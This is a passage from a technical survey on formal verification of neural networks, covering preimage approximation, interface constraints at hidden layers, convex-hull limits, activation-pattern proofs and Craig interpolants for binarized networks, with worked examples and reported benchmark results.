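R may also include harmless activations. In the original example, the larger region h1 + h2 > 1.2 is also unreachable, and proving this excludes more of the square. If R is enlarged to h1 + h2 > 0.8, some real inputs reach it, such as x = 0.9, but the output there is 0.9, which does not violate the property.

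### Ruling out a region with outer approximations

The inputs that land in R form its preimage, and R is unreachable exactly when none of them lie in X. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, compute preimages exactly by working backwards one layer at a time. Linear constraints on a weighted sum are also linear constraints on its inputs, but a ReLU layer requires a separate case for each activation pattern.

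For h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5 in the running example, this gives x ≥ 1.5 and x ≤ −1.5, both outside X. Forets and Schilling used an empty preimage to prove that a small network trained to approximate a parabola never outputs a negative number. However, a preimage can have exponentially many pieces.

An outer approximation is a simpler set that contains the whole preimage. If it is empty, the preimage is empty too and R is unreachable. If it is not empty, the check is inconclusive, because every input in the approximation may lie outside the preimage.

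INVPROP, the algorithm of Kotha and colleagues, builds outer approximations from half-spaces. Applied to N1 and R, it works as follows:

1. Choose a direction c in the input space.
2. Compute a lower bound on c · x over every x in X with N1(x) in R.
3. Keep the half-space where c · x is at least that bound, since it contains the whole preimage.
4. Repeat for other directions and intersect the half-spaces.

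Computing the best bound in step 2 requires solving a mixed-integer program. INVPROP relaxes each undecided ReLU to linear constraints and works with the dual of the resulting linear program. Every permitted choice of dual variables gives a valid bound, so INVPROP can improve the bound by gradient ascent on a GPU, without a linear programming solver. The constraints that define R also narrow the possible values in earlier layers, so INVPROP repeatedly tightens the bounds on those layers, as related linear programs can do in an ordinary proof.

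On the running example, the relaxation's upper bounds, (1 + x)/2 for h1 and (1 − x)/2 for h2, add up to 1, so the approximation for the bad triangle is empty and the triangle is unreachable. Now let R be the square given by a tolerance of 0.5 around (1, 1), where both activations are at least 0.5. The first bound requires x ≥ 0 and the second requires x ≤ 0, so x = 0 remains and the approximation is not empty, even though x = 0 actually produces (0, 0), far from R. Splitting X at 0 fixes this. Each neuron is then either on or off throughout each half, so the relaxation is exact and the approximation is empty on both halves.

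In 2023, Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a small control system to find the states that reach an obstacle within ten steps. INVPROP took 17.89 seconds, and its approximation had 1.46 times the volume of the true set. ReBreach-LP, the previous best tool, took 42.86 seconds and returned a set with 4,021 times the true volume.

A mixed-integer program and INVPROP can also both bound the inputs that a classifier treats as familiar. The mixed-integer program took 1,562 seconds and gave a ratio of 1.47. INVPROP took 3.77 seconds and gave a ratio of 4.39. With the input domain divided into four parts, INVPROP took 12.02 seconds and gave a ratio of 1.14.

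These ratios are only indirect evidence about realizability checks. They divide by the volume of the true preimage, which is zero whenever R is unreachable, so they do not measure how often the approximation is also empty in that case. Most of the networks were also small. Kotha and colleagues expect boxes to work best when the input has many dimensions, and they note that refining the bounds of every layer takes time quadratic in the network's depth.

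### Finding real inputs with inner approximations

An inner approximation lies entirely inside the preimage, so every input in it produces an activation in R. If R contains only bad activations, a non-empty inner approximation therefore refutes the property. An empty one doesn't settle whether the property holds, because the preimage may contain inputs that the approximation missed.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both inner and outer approximations. Suppose R is the set of activations where some function g is at least zero. A linear lower bound on g(N1(x)) gives an inner approximation, because g is at least zero wherever the lower bound is. A linear upper bound gives an outer approximation, because g can be at least zero only where the upper bound is. When the bounds are loose, PREMAP splits the inputs into smaller regions, either along an input coordinate or by whether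 a particular neuron is on, and takes the union of the results.

In the running example, let X run from −2 to 2 and let R be h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. The true preimage is two intervals, from −2 to −1.5 and from 1.5 to 2. The bounds h1 ≥ x and h2 ≥ 0 give h1 + h2 ≥ x, so the inner approximation contains every x from 1.5 to 2 but misses the other interval, which is half of the real violations. The upper bounds h1 ≤ (x + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (2 − x)/2 add up to 2 for every x, so the outer approximation is all of X.

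Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an exact method on a parking task with two inputs and on nine networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They asked for at least 90 percent of the true volume from inside and at most 110 percent from outside. The average results were:

| Task | Exact method | PREMAP, inner | PREMAP, outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 3,175 s, 13 polytopes | 1.12 s, 4 polytopes, 94.5% of volume | 1.15 s, 4 polytopes, 108.1% of volume |
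| Collision avoidance | 6,363 s, 131 polytopes | 10.8 s, 15 polytopes, 90.8% of volume | 1.05 s, 1 polytope, 104.1% of volume |

On the parking task, INVPROP's outer approximation was slightly better, at 105.9 percent in 0.84 seconds. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) made PREMAP at least ten times faster on control tasks and extended it to convolutional networks. In its tests on images with a small altered patch, three times as many non-trivial cases finished within the time limit.

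Inner approximations are probably less useful for a realizability check than one would expect from these numbers. They aim to cover a large volume, but a single input is enough to refute a property. The newer version also uses random samples to decide where to look, and when it builds an inner approximation, it can drop a branch in which no sample lands in the target set. Dropping the branch is sound, but it can miss a small group of real violations. If the group is large enough for samples to hit it, running those samples through the network already reveals the violation. The inner approximation then adds an estimate of how many inputs fail, which helps in judging how serious the problem is.

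### An early layer-by-layer method

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, had to relate hidden activations to inputs in one of the early verification tools for image classifiers, DLV. They wanted to show that all images in a region η₀ around an image x receive the same class as x. For each layer k they choose a region ηₖ around the activation of x and impose three conditions:

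1. ηₖ is a set of activations of layer k.
2. ηₖ contains the activation that x produces at layer k.
3. ηₖ₋₁ ⊆ ψₖ(ηₖ), where ψₖ maps activations of layer k back to layer k−1.

If ψₖ is the inverse of the layer's function, the third condition means that layer k maps everything in ηₖ₋₁ into ηₖ. This is the first premise of the composition rule, applied to one layer. So if ηₖ is safe, meaning that every activation in it leads to the same class as x, then ηₖ₋₁ is safe too.

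Since the regions can contain infinitely many activations, DLV explores them in finite steps, which the paper calls manipulations. A step changes some activations by fixed amounts and spans a box between its two ends. The steps available at an activation are valid if the activation lies in the interior of the union of their boxes. If a region is safe, no sequence of steps changes the class. The converse holds if the steps are minimal, meaning that no step can be split into two finer steps at an activation whose class differs from the classes at both ends.

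Safety with respect to the steps at layer k carries back to layer k−1 under another condition. For every activation in ηₖ₋₁ and every valid step from it, a chain of valid steps at layer k must lead from the activation that layer k computes before the step to exactly the one it computes after.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical, though there is a smallest useful step because pixel values are discrete. To save time, DLV also weakens the condition on chains, requiring only that the target lie in the box of the chain's last step and that this step be no longer than a chosen precision ε. Their theorem about carrying safety back assumes the exact condition, so it does not cover this shortcut.

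According to Huang and colleagues, a hidden activation that changes the class is an adversarial example for the input region η₀ only if η₀ contains an image that produces it. DLV uses the SMT solver Z3 to work back through the layers and discards activations for which it finds no image.

A solver can safely discard a hidden activation for which it finds no input if it considers every possible value at the layers in between. Suppose one layer computes u = ReLU(x) and the next computes v = ReLU(u). Both u = −1 and u = 0 give v = 0, but an input can produce only u = 0. A solver that tried only u = −1 would wrongly discard v = 0.

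In a test with two inputs and hidden layers of 20 neurons, steps at the first hidden layer revealed a change of class that the eight steps at the input had missed. DLV also handled VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, by changing at most 20,000 of the 3.2 million activations in its second layer. It found an altered input image of a street sign that the network classified as a "bird house". For another sign it found no change of class, but this result covers only the activations it was allowed to change.

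## Removing an unreachable region from the interface set

When a realizability check shows that no permitted input produces the hidden counterexample h*, refinement may remove h* from the interface set. Removing only h* is sound but barely advances the proof.

### Why removing one activation is not enough

A ReLU network is continuous, so if N2's output is above the limit at h*, it is also above the limit at every activation close enough to h*. After (1, 1) is removed from the square in the running example, the verifier can therefore keep returning neighbours such as (0.999, 1). The sequence must end in 32-bit arithmetic, but the square contains about 35 trillion pairs of 32-bit numbers beyond the line h1 + h2 = 1.5.

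Some verifiers would not accept the new set. Within the square, "h is not (1, 1)" means "h1 < 1 or h2 < 1", a disjunction of strict inequalities. Agate, a competition tool that Ladner and colleagues describe, could not parse strict inequalities when its developer submitted it.

A realizability check with a tolerance ε lets refinement remove a box around h*. If ε is 0.01, each box covers at most 0.0004 of the square's area. The bad triangle beyond the line has an area of 0.125, so covering it takes at least 313 boxes. The number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With ten neurons, a bad region that fills an eighth of the unit cube needs more than 10^16 boxes of the same width.

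Removing a large box works much better here. The check still finds no input that reaches (1, 1) within a tolerance of 0.6, so every activation with both h1 and h2 above 0.4 can be removed. The largest remaining sum is 1.4, which proves the property. But the remaining set is L-shaped, so a verifier that accepts only convex sets has to check its two arms separately.

### A linear constraint that keeps every reachable activation

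A linear constraint removes everything on one side of a plane, and a convex set stays convex when it does so. Finding one takes three steps:

1. Choose weights c, one for each neuron at the cut.
2. Find a number d such that c·N1(x) ≤ d for every x in X.
3. Keep only the activations h in I with c·h ≤ d.

Step 2 is an ordinary query about N1, with an extra output neuron that computes the weighted sum. Step 3 cannot remove a reachable activation, because every reachable activation is N1(x) for some x in X and therefore satisfies the bound. Step 3 removes h* exactly when d is below c·h*.

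Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, derive the same kind of constraint for a network's outputs and also use it at hidden layers. The smallest valid d is the maximum of c·N1(x) over X. Any larger d is also valid, so an incomplete verifier can supply one, but a looser bound makes the constraint remove less. In the running example with c = (1, 1), adding the two neurons' separate upper bounds gives d = 2, which does not remove (1, 1) because its coordinates sum to 2. The relaxation h1 ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2 gives d = 1, which removes it.

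If a valid constraint removes h*, then h* is spurious, and no separate realizability check is needed. If some x in X produced h*, then c·h* would equal c·N1(x), which is at most d, so the constraint would not remove h*. The same argument shows that every other point beyond the plane is spurious. Failing to remove h* leaves open whether it is spurious, since the bound may be loose or the weights unsuitable.

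The proof about N2 relies on the constraint, so the whole proof is unsound if d is too small. In the running example, the reachable activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie exactly on the line h1 + h2 = 1. If a rounding error turned d = 1 into 0.9999999, the interface set would lose both. Rounding d up is safe, and in this example any value up to 1.5 is good enough.

A certificate gives stronger protection against such errors. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a solver in which a learned linear constraint comes with non-negative multipliers that derive it from constraints already known to hold. In the running example, the relaxation gives h1 − x/2 ≤ 1/2 and h2 + x/2 ≤ 1/2. With a multiplier of 1 for each, x cancels and the sum is h1 + h2 ≤ 1. A checker only has to repeat the addition in exact fractions. Gokavarapu also proves that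 adding a valid constraint never invalidates an earlier proof, so constraints can accumulate from one round to the next. The design is sound in theory, but the paper only outlines the experiments needed to test its speed.

### The constraint that proves the running example

The bounds on h1 and h2 in the running example are already exact, so no interval interface is tight enough to prove that y is at most 1.5. Adding the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 1 reduces the square to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The largest y on this triangle is 1, so the proof about N2 succeeds.

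Bounding h1 + h2 over X is the original problem, as it was with the region check, and the same happens with any linear N2. Suppose N2(h) = w·h + b and the property is that the output is at most t. The obvious weights are c = w, and the constraint then removes every violation if d is at most t − b. Proving that bound means proving w·N1(x) + b ≤ t for every x in X, which is the property itself. The split can save work only if N2 still contains nonlinear layers and a few facts about N1 are enough to show that N2's output is at most t.

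### Choosing the weights

For a nonlinear N2, one candidate for c is the gradient of N2's output at h*, the direction in which the violation grows fastest. It takes very little computation, but it can fail. In the earlier example, y = 2h1 + h2 − ReLU(h1 − h2), the limit is 1.5, and the hidden counterexample h* is (1, 0.5), where y is 2. Near this point y = h1 + 2h2, so the gradient is (1, 2) and c·h* is 2. The reachable activation (0, 1) gives the same weighted sum, so d cannot be lower than 2 and the constraint does not exclude h*. The network's output at (0, 1) is only 1, because y = 2h1 + h2 there.

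The weights (1, 1) work better. The sum at (1, 0.5) is 1.5, which exceeds d = 1, so the constraint removes that point. On the remaining triangle, y is largest at (0.5, 0.5), where it is exactly 1.5, so this one constraint completes the proof. Here the query about N1 is simpler than the original problem because it leaves out the ReLU in N2. But the proof has no slack. If d were rounded up to 1.0001, the largest y would be 1.50015 and the proof would fail.

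A search for weights can also start from the reachable activations. It runs N1 on some sample inputs, finds the point p closest to h* among all weighted averages of the resulting activations, and sets c = h* − p. With the samples −1, 0 and 1, the point closest to (1, 0.5) is (0.75, 0.25), so c = (0.25, 0.25), which has the same direction as (1, 1). A verifier still has to prove the bound d, because the samples may not cover every input. If the verifier instead finds an input whose weighted sum is at least c·h*, the search adds that input to the samples and continues.

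Khalife and colleagues combine samples and proofs in a similar way for single activation functions such as tanh. They fit quadratic inequalities to points on the function's graph and to points off it that the inequalities should exclude, then prove each inequality separately. A spurious h* would correspond to one of the points to exclude.

At hidden layers, however, they choose the directions in advance, without a counterexample. They bound each neuron from above and below, and can then add either the directions that the next layer's weights amplify most or the sums and differences of pairs of neurons. The pair constraints include the difference bounds that Cheng and colleagues took from training images. In the running example, either addition would supply the direction (1, 1). But a layer of 50 neurons has 4,900 pair constraints, and each requires solving a separate semidefinite program,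 an optimization that becomes slow as networks grow.

Their method took 378 seconds on average to bound the two outputs of random tanh networks with 40 inputs and six hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA, a tool that propagates simpler sets, took 0.12 seconds, but its output intervals were 29 percent wider. Those runs did not include the hidden-layer constraints, but they suggest that this method would be slow with many directions. A hidden counterexample could at least show which few directions are worth the time.

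### Using the constraint in the proof about N2

The verifier for N2 now has to handle a box with a corner cut off. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB query language could not express linear arithmetic constraints, and the developers of version 2.0 set out to fix this. Verifying the query is harder than stating it, because the fastest verifiers compute their bounds over boxes.

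Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, show how to use a linear constraint without calling a general solver. To bound a linear function over a box with one extra constraint, they give the constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0 and choose the β that yields the best bound. In the running example, any h in the square with h1 + h2 ≤ 1 satisfies

h1 + h2 ≤ (1 − β)(h1 + h2) + β

Over the square, the right-hand side is at most 2 − β if β is between 0 and 1, and at most β if β is larger. The best choice is β = 1, which gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1. In general, the bound is piecewise linear in β, and sorting its breakpoints is enough to find the optimum.

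With several constraints, Zhou and colleagues adjust one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy, even when they stopped it after ten iterations. They describe another method that needs less computation, which replaces the constrained set with the smallest box around it. This would not help in the running example, because the smallest box around the triangle is the original square.

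Zhou and colleagues take their constraints from case splits and output bounds and use them to narrow the network's own input set. This reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96 percent. The cut is the input layer of N2, so the same calculation should work for interface constraints, but they did not test this.

### The convex-hull limit

Valid linear constraints, meaning those that every reachable activation satisfies, cannot remove a weighted average of reachable activations. Suppose h is an average of reachable activations p1, …, pk, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every valid constraint has c·pi ≤ d for each i, and averaging these inequalities with the same weights gives c·h ≤ d. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the reachable set, so refinement by linear constraints can never shrink the interface set below this hull.

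Linear constraints can, in principle, shrink the interface set to the convex hull of N1(X). If X is a box and N1 is a ReLU network, the hull has finitely many flat sides, though possibly an enormous number, and each corresponds to one constraint with an exact bound. With a complete verifier for N2, linear constraints can therefore finish the proof exactly when N2 gives an acceptable output at every point in the hull.

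A slightly different N2 shows what goes wrong otherwise. Keep N1 and X from the running example, let N2 compute the smaller of the two activations, and require the output to be at most 0.25:

N2(h) = min(h1, h2) = h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2)

At least one of the two activations is zero for every input, so the true output is always 0. The convex hull of the reachable activations is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It contains the unreachable point (0.5, 0.5), where N2 outputs 0.5. This hidden counterexample is spurious, but it is the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any linear constraint that removes it also removes at least one of those reachable points. The lowest upper bound that linear constraints can prove for this network's output is therefore 0.5.

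Two runs of N1, on x = 1 and x = −1, are enough to show this. More generally, a linear program can test whether h* is a weighted average of activations that N1 has already produced on sample inputs. If it is, there is no point in trying further weights. When h* lies in the hull, m + 1 reachable activations are enough to show it, where m is the number of neurons at the cut, though finding the right ones may be hard.

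The hull also limits verifiers that never split a proof. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) study relaxations that process one layer at a time but may use any linear constraints between that layer's inputs and outputs. They prove that, for any hidden layer, even the tightest such relaxation gives output bounds no better than the exact range of N2 over the hull of N1(X). A split proof with the hull as its interface set and a complete verifier for N2 can therefore prove everything that such a relaxation can.

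Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The reachable set at the hidden layer is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 on the reachable set. It is 0 at (1, 1), the midpoint of the two tips, so no layer-by-layer relaxation can prove a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

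Relaxations that treat several neighbouring layers together can avoid the problem in a given network, but no fixed fraction of the depth is enough for all networks. Mao and colleagues show this by inserting layers that copy their input until no group of layers spans both halves. They formalized all their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

### Interface sets made of several pieces

The way past the hull is to give up on a single convex interface set. In the min example, divide X at zero and apply the composition rule to each half:

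| Inputs | Interface set | Output of N2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 1, h2 = 0 | 0 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | h1 = 0, 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 1 | 0 |

Every permitted input belongs to at least one half, so the two proofs together cover X. Both interface sets are boxes, and their union is exactly the L. These boxes would also have proved the original property, that h1 + h2 is at most 1.5, without any constraint on the sum. This approach requires four queries instead of two.

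Dividing X helps whenever N1 maps each part to a convex set, because taking the hull then adds no unreachable points. Dividing X by the activation pattern of N1 always achieves this, but there may be exponentially many patterns. A coarser division is often enough. For example, a single neuron ReLU(x) maps [−1, 1] onto [0, 1], which is convex even though the neuron is on for some inputs and off for others.

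Mao and colleagues prove a related result for whole networks. If every layer maps each part of X to a convex set with flat sides, their tightest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. In the worst case, this approach needs no more parts than a method that keeps splitting until every neuron is fixed, and in one of their examples it needs exponentially fewer.

One can also split the activations and leave X whole. A single query about N1 can establish that no input makes both h1 and h2 exceed 0.2. The interface set is then "h1 ≤ 0.2 or h2 ≤ 0.2", and N2 outputs at most 0.2 on either part. This set is the original large box with a square of side 0.8 removed at the corner (1, 1). The proof takes one query about N1 and two about N2, though the solver for N1 may well have to consider positive and negative x separately anyway.

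### Activation patterns as interface sets

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) used activation patterns at a hidden layer to split proofs. A pattern requires some neurons to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. In the min example, "the second neuron is off" holds for x ≥ 0 and "the first neuron is off" holds for x ≤ 0, and each pattern guarantees an output of 0. Patterns only compare individual neurons with zero, so they cannot express h1 + h2 ≤ 1. Gopinath and colleagues left weighted sums of neurons for future work.

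Their rule is the composition rule with a pattern σ as the interface set. Every input in a region A must satisfy σ, and every input that satisfies σ must produce the required output B. Logicians call an intermediate statement like σ an interpolant. Candidates for σ come from decision trees, which use the activations of sample inputs to learn which on and off states go with a given output.

If the solver finds a counterexample to "σ implies B", the method strengthens the pattern by adding every neuron in the layer that has the same state in all sample inputs matching σ. If the proof still fails, the method fixes all the layer's neurons to their states for one of those inputs, and if that fails too, it discards the pattern. Unlike a linear constraint with a proved bound, a strengthened pattern may exclude reachable activations, so a later query checks whether A implies the pattern.

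They tried this on one ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, using 384,221 sample inputs. The three properties they chose all require the advisory "clear of conflict". For each of them, the same pattern at layer 5 covered the most sample inputs in A:

| Property | Sample inputs in A that match the pattern | Direct proof | With patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | about 31 min | 7 min |
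| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | no answer after 12 h | 1 h, plus jobs of up to 2 h 10 min |
| 3 | 256 of 441 | about 5 h | 6 min, plus jobs of up to 1 h 30 min |

For property 1, the learned pattern implied the right advisory only after it was strengthened to constrain 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Proving that the pattern implies the advisory then took 5 minutes, and proving that A implies the pattern took 2. Even this narrow pattern held for all of A, perhaps because A is small and the cut is late in the network.

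The 7 minutes do not include learning the patterns, which took about four and a half minutes for all layers. The second premise, "σ implies B", also differed from the one in the composition rule because it covers all inputs to the whole network that match σ. Gopinath and colleagues modified their solver, Reluplex, to impose the pattern on hidden neurons. The second query therefore apparently still contained N1, which rules out activations that no input can produce, but not those that only inputs outside A produce.

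Reluplex was also much slower than current verifiers are expected to be. The 2026 competition allowed six hours for 186 ACAS Xu queries, an average of less than two minutes each, though its queries differ from these three. The ratio of 7 to 31 minutes may therefore be a poor guide to how much time a split would save today.

### Did the other two proofs cover the whole input region?

For properties 2 and 3, many sample inputs in A did not match the pattern, so A does not imply the pattern and the rule did not apply. Gopinath and colleagues divided A instead. They collected the full activation patterns, up to layer 5, of the sample inputs that matched the layer-5 pattern. For each full pattern, they checked that every input in A with that pattern leads to the right advisory. These checks ran in parallel and took an hour for property 2 and 6 minutes for property 3.

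That left the inputs in A that matched none of the collected patterns. The set of these inputs has a complicated shape, so for each collected pattern they computed a box of inputs inside the pattern's region. They then divided everything in A outside the boxes into parts and checked those in parallel as well.

The two groups of checks cover all of A. The first group covers every collected pattern, and any input inside one of the boxes has such a pattern. The second group covers every input outside the boxes. Some inputs fall under both groups, which only wastes time.

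However, neither proof used the layer-5 pattern as an interface set. Gopinath and colleagues explain in a footnote that the pattern implied the advisory only after strengthening, so showing that an input matches the original pattern would not have been enough. They had to check the network's final output each time, and used the pattern only as a guide for dividing the inputs. Property 1 is therefore their only example of a proof split at a hidden layer.

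The times are also hard to compare with those of the direct proofs. Gopinath and colleagues report the longest job in the second group, but not the number of jobs or their total time. They ran Reluplex on an eight-core server. If all eight cores were busy throughout, the split proof of property 3 would have used almost 13 hours of processor time, compared with about 5 hours for the direct proof. Property 2 is better evidence, since the direct attempt reached the 12-hour limit without an answer.

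### From patterns to thresholds

In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) turned the method into an automated tool of the same name. Prophecy can also learn rules that compare a neuron's value with a number other than zero. A decision tree could then describe the thick L in the running example with two rules, "h1 ≤ 0.4" and "h1 > 0.4 and h2 ≤ 0.4". Each condition still concerns one neuron, so the rules cannot use weighted sums of neurons.

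To prove a rule, Prophecy takes the training inputs that match it, records the range of each input and each activation at the chosen layer, and gives these ranges to the solver Marabou. On a handwritten-digit classifier, it proved a 12-condition rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule about the digit 2, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three, and the attempt took 20 minutes. Such a proof covers only inputs within the recorded ranges, so a new image can match the rule and still fall outside the proof.

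If the proof fails, Prophecy fixes the layer's activations to the values that one training input produces, and if necessary fixes the input as well. The procedure always ends with a proof because the last query concerns a single input whose output is already known. This is reasonable for explaining a classification but of little use for refining an interface set. An interface set with only one activation vector cannot contain the reachable set unless N1 gives the same result for every permitted input. The 2025 paper recommends splitting proofs with these rules but gives no new timings for this use.

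### Whether any tool adds constraints in this way

The steps derived above fit together into a loop:

1. Try to prove N2 on the current interface set, and stop if the proof succeeds.
2. Otherwise, use the hidden counterexample h* to choose weights c, and compute a bound d on c·N1(x) over X.
3. If d is below c·h*, add the constraint and return to step 1.
4. If not, try a tighter bound or other weights, look for an input that produces h*, or divide X.

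This loop follows from the definitions, but no tool described in 2026 appears to run it at a ReLU cut, and nobody seems to have published a test of it. CORA is probably the closest of the 13 competition entrants that Ladner and colleagues describe. It repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs, but it does this at the network's input, where no realizability check is needed.

Other recent methods use parts of the loop. Li and colleagues use a spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split. They compute it from the verifier's linear bound by setting each input to its lower or upper limit according to the sign of its weight. The same shortcut would always return a corner if applied to N2 on a box, such as (1, 1) in the running example. Once the interface set has an added linear constraint, it is no longer a box, and the shortcut may return a point outside it. *Branch and Bound for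 Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also adds constraints in response to a spurious counterexample, but it divides the problem into two cases that both need a proof.

Two further papers describe methods that learn constraints on activation patterns. The solver in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) turns a refuted subproblem into a combination of on and off neuron states that cannot occur, shortens the combination where possible, and reuses it in later checks. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) adds constraints that exclude impossible patterns one after another. On a network with 24 hidden neurons and 100 test samples, every kind of constraint it used led to the same verdicts, but some needed far fewer rounds.

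Constraints of this kind could be useful at a cut because they can exclude points inside the hull. In the min example, the constraint that h1 and h2 are never both on excludes (0.5, 0.5), which no linear constraint on the activations can do. The solver for N2 would then have to consider h1 = 0 and h2 = 0 as separate cases, and the output is 0 in both.

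## Logical interpolants at the cut in binarized networks

Each neuron in a binarized network has only two possible outputs, so knowing which neurons at the cut are on determines their values, unlike in a ReLU network. An interface set is therefore a logical formula over the bits at the cut. As early as 2018, researchers built a tool that refines such formulas in a loop, starting from N1 instead of N2.

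### Interface sets as Craig interpolants

Suppose two formulas A and B contradict each other, so that no assignment of values satisfies both. A Craig interpolant for them is a formula I with three properties:

1. A implies I.
2. I and B contradict each other.
3. I contains only variables that occur in both A and B.

For a split network, let A be "x is in X and h = N1(x)", and let B be "y = N2(h) and y is outside Y". A and B contradict each other exactly when the property is true, and the only variables they share are the activations h. The first and second conditions on I are then the first and second premises of the composition rule. So a formula over h is an interpolant exactly when it describes a valid interface set.

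Craig's theorem guarantees that an interpolant exists whenever A and B contradict each other, which fits the earlier result that a true property has a split proof at every hidden layer. Rümmer (2025) notes in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* that in some theories every interpolant needs a quantifier, such as "there is an x for which". An interface set of that form could merely restate that h is reachable. Interpolants in linear arithmetic over the real numbers never need quantifiers, so if linear constraints describe X and Y, a ReLU network always has an interpolant made of linear constraints on h, joined by "and" and "or", although it may be enormous.

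One can also get an interpolant without splitting the search. According to Gurfinkel and Vizel's *DRUPing for Interpolants*, the usual method takes a solver's proof that A and B contradict each other and turns its steps into "and" and "or" gates. But the solver must first prove the whole property, so this saves no work on that proof.

### Refinement for programs

The cycle of counterexample, check and refinement comes from hardware and software verification, where it is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. In the version Rümmer describes, the verifier replaces a program's many states with a few abstract ones, which record only whether certain conditions hold. It then looks for an abstract path to an error. If the real program cannot follow that path, the path is a spurious counterexample, and the formulas for its steps contradict each other. Interpolants between successive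 steps supply new conditions to record. With these added, no abstract path of the same length reaches an error, though a path of another length still might.

One of his examples is a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, keeping the current number in a and the next in b. The program should never return a negative number. After one pass through the loop, both variables equal 1, but the rest of the argument needs only the interpolant b ≥ 1, because the second pass copies b into a.

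### The generator and the verifier

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a cut in a neural network. In a binarized network, nearly all weights and activations are −1 or 1, and logical encodings write the activations as 0 or 1. A neuron is on when enough of its inputs have the value that its weights favour. This is a counting condition, so a Boolean formula can express it exactly. A SAT solver can search for true and false values that satisfy the formula.

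They wanted to know whether a small change to an image could change the network's answer, and they wrote the question as two formulas:

- Gen, the generator: the change is within the permitted limit, and the first block of the network turns the changed image into the bits h.
- Ver, the verifier: the rest of the network turns h into a wrong class.

Gen corresponds to A above and Ver to B. The search runs as follows:

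1. Find a solution of Gen. If there is none, the network is robust on this image. Otherwise the solution contains a changed image and its activation ĥ.
2. Look for a solution of Ver with h fixed to ĥ. If there is one, the network misclassifies the changed image, and the search stops.
3. Otherwise, have the solver report which bits of ĥ it used to reach a contradiction. These bits are an unsatisfiable core.
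4. Add a clause to Gen that blocks every activation with the same values on those bits, and return to step 1.

Running N2 on ĥ would be enough to decide step 2. The solver's purpose is to produce the core, which extends the result for ĥ to many other activations.

### What the blocking clause means

The statement that h agrees with ĥ on the core's bits, written I, is an interpolant between h = ĥ and Ver, because h = ĥ implies I and I contradicts Ver. The negation of I therefore follows from Ver alone. Adding that negation to Gen cannot exclude a misclassified image, because no activation that satisfies I leads to a wrong class.

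Narodytska and colleagues describe I slightly differently, as an interpolant between Gen and the version of Ver in which h is fixed to ĥ. Taken literally, this description would make the method unsound. Gen implies any such interpolant, so adding the interpolant's negation would make Gen unsatisfiable, and the search would stop after the first harmless activation and report the network as robust. Cores avoid this problem because Gen generally does not imply them.

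The search produces an interpolant between Gen and Ver only when it ends in a proof. Let I1, …, Ik be the cores found by then. The original Gen has no solution that avoids all of them, so it implies "I1 or … or Ik". Each core contradicts Ver, so the disjunction does too. *Computing Interpolants without Proofs*, by Chockler, Ivrii and Matsliah, gives essentially the same loop for any two Boolean formulas and proves that it terminates with a valid interpolant when the formulas contradict each other.

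They also found that the cores a solver reports are often far from minimal. To shorten a core, they drop one bit at a time and keep the shorter core if the contradiction remains. Each attempt requires another solver call, but a shorter core covers more activations, and in their experiments the loop then took significantly fewer rounds.

### A three-bit example

A binary variant of the running example has an integer input x from −2 to 2 and three neurons at the cut. The first is on when x ≥ 1, the second when x ≤ −1, and the third when x ≥ 2.

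| x | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

N2 ignores h3 and produces a forbidden output when h1 and h2 are both on, as in the hidden patterns 110 and 111. No input reaches either pattern.

Suppose Gen first proposes x = 2, with activation 101. The output is acceptable, and the solver might report the core "h1 = 1 and h2 = 0". This core shrinks to "h2 = 0", because h1 and h2 cannot both be on when h2 is off. Blocking the smaller core removes 000, 001, 100 and 101 at once. All of these are reachable except 001, which is harmless.

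Gen must now propose an activation with h2 = 1, such as 010 from x = −1. The core is "h1 = 0". Any further proposal would need both h1 and h2 on, which no input achieves, so the search ends after two harmless proposals. The interface set, "h2 = 0 or h1 = 0", contains six of the eight activations.

### Starting from the other end

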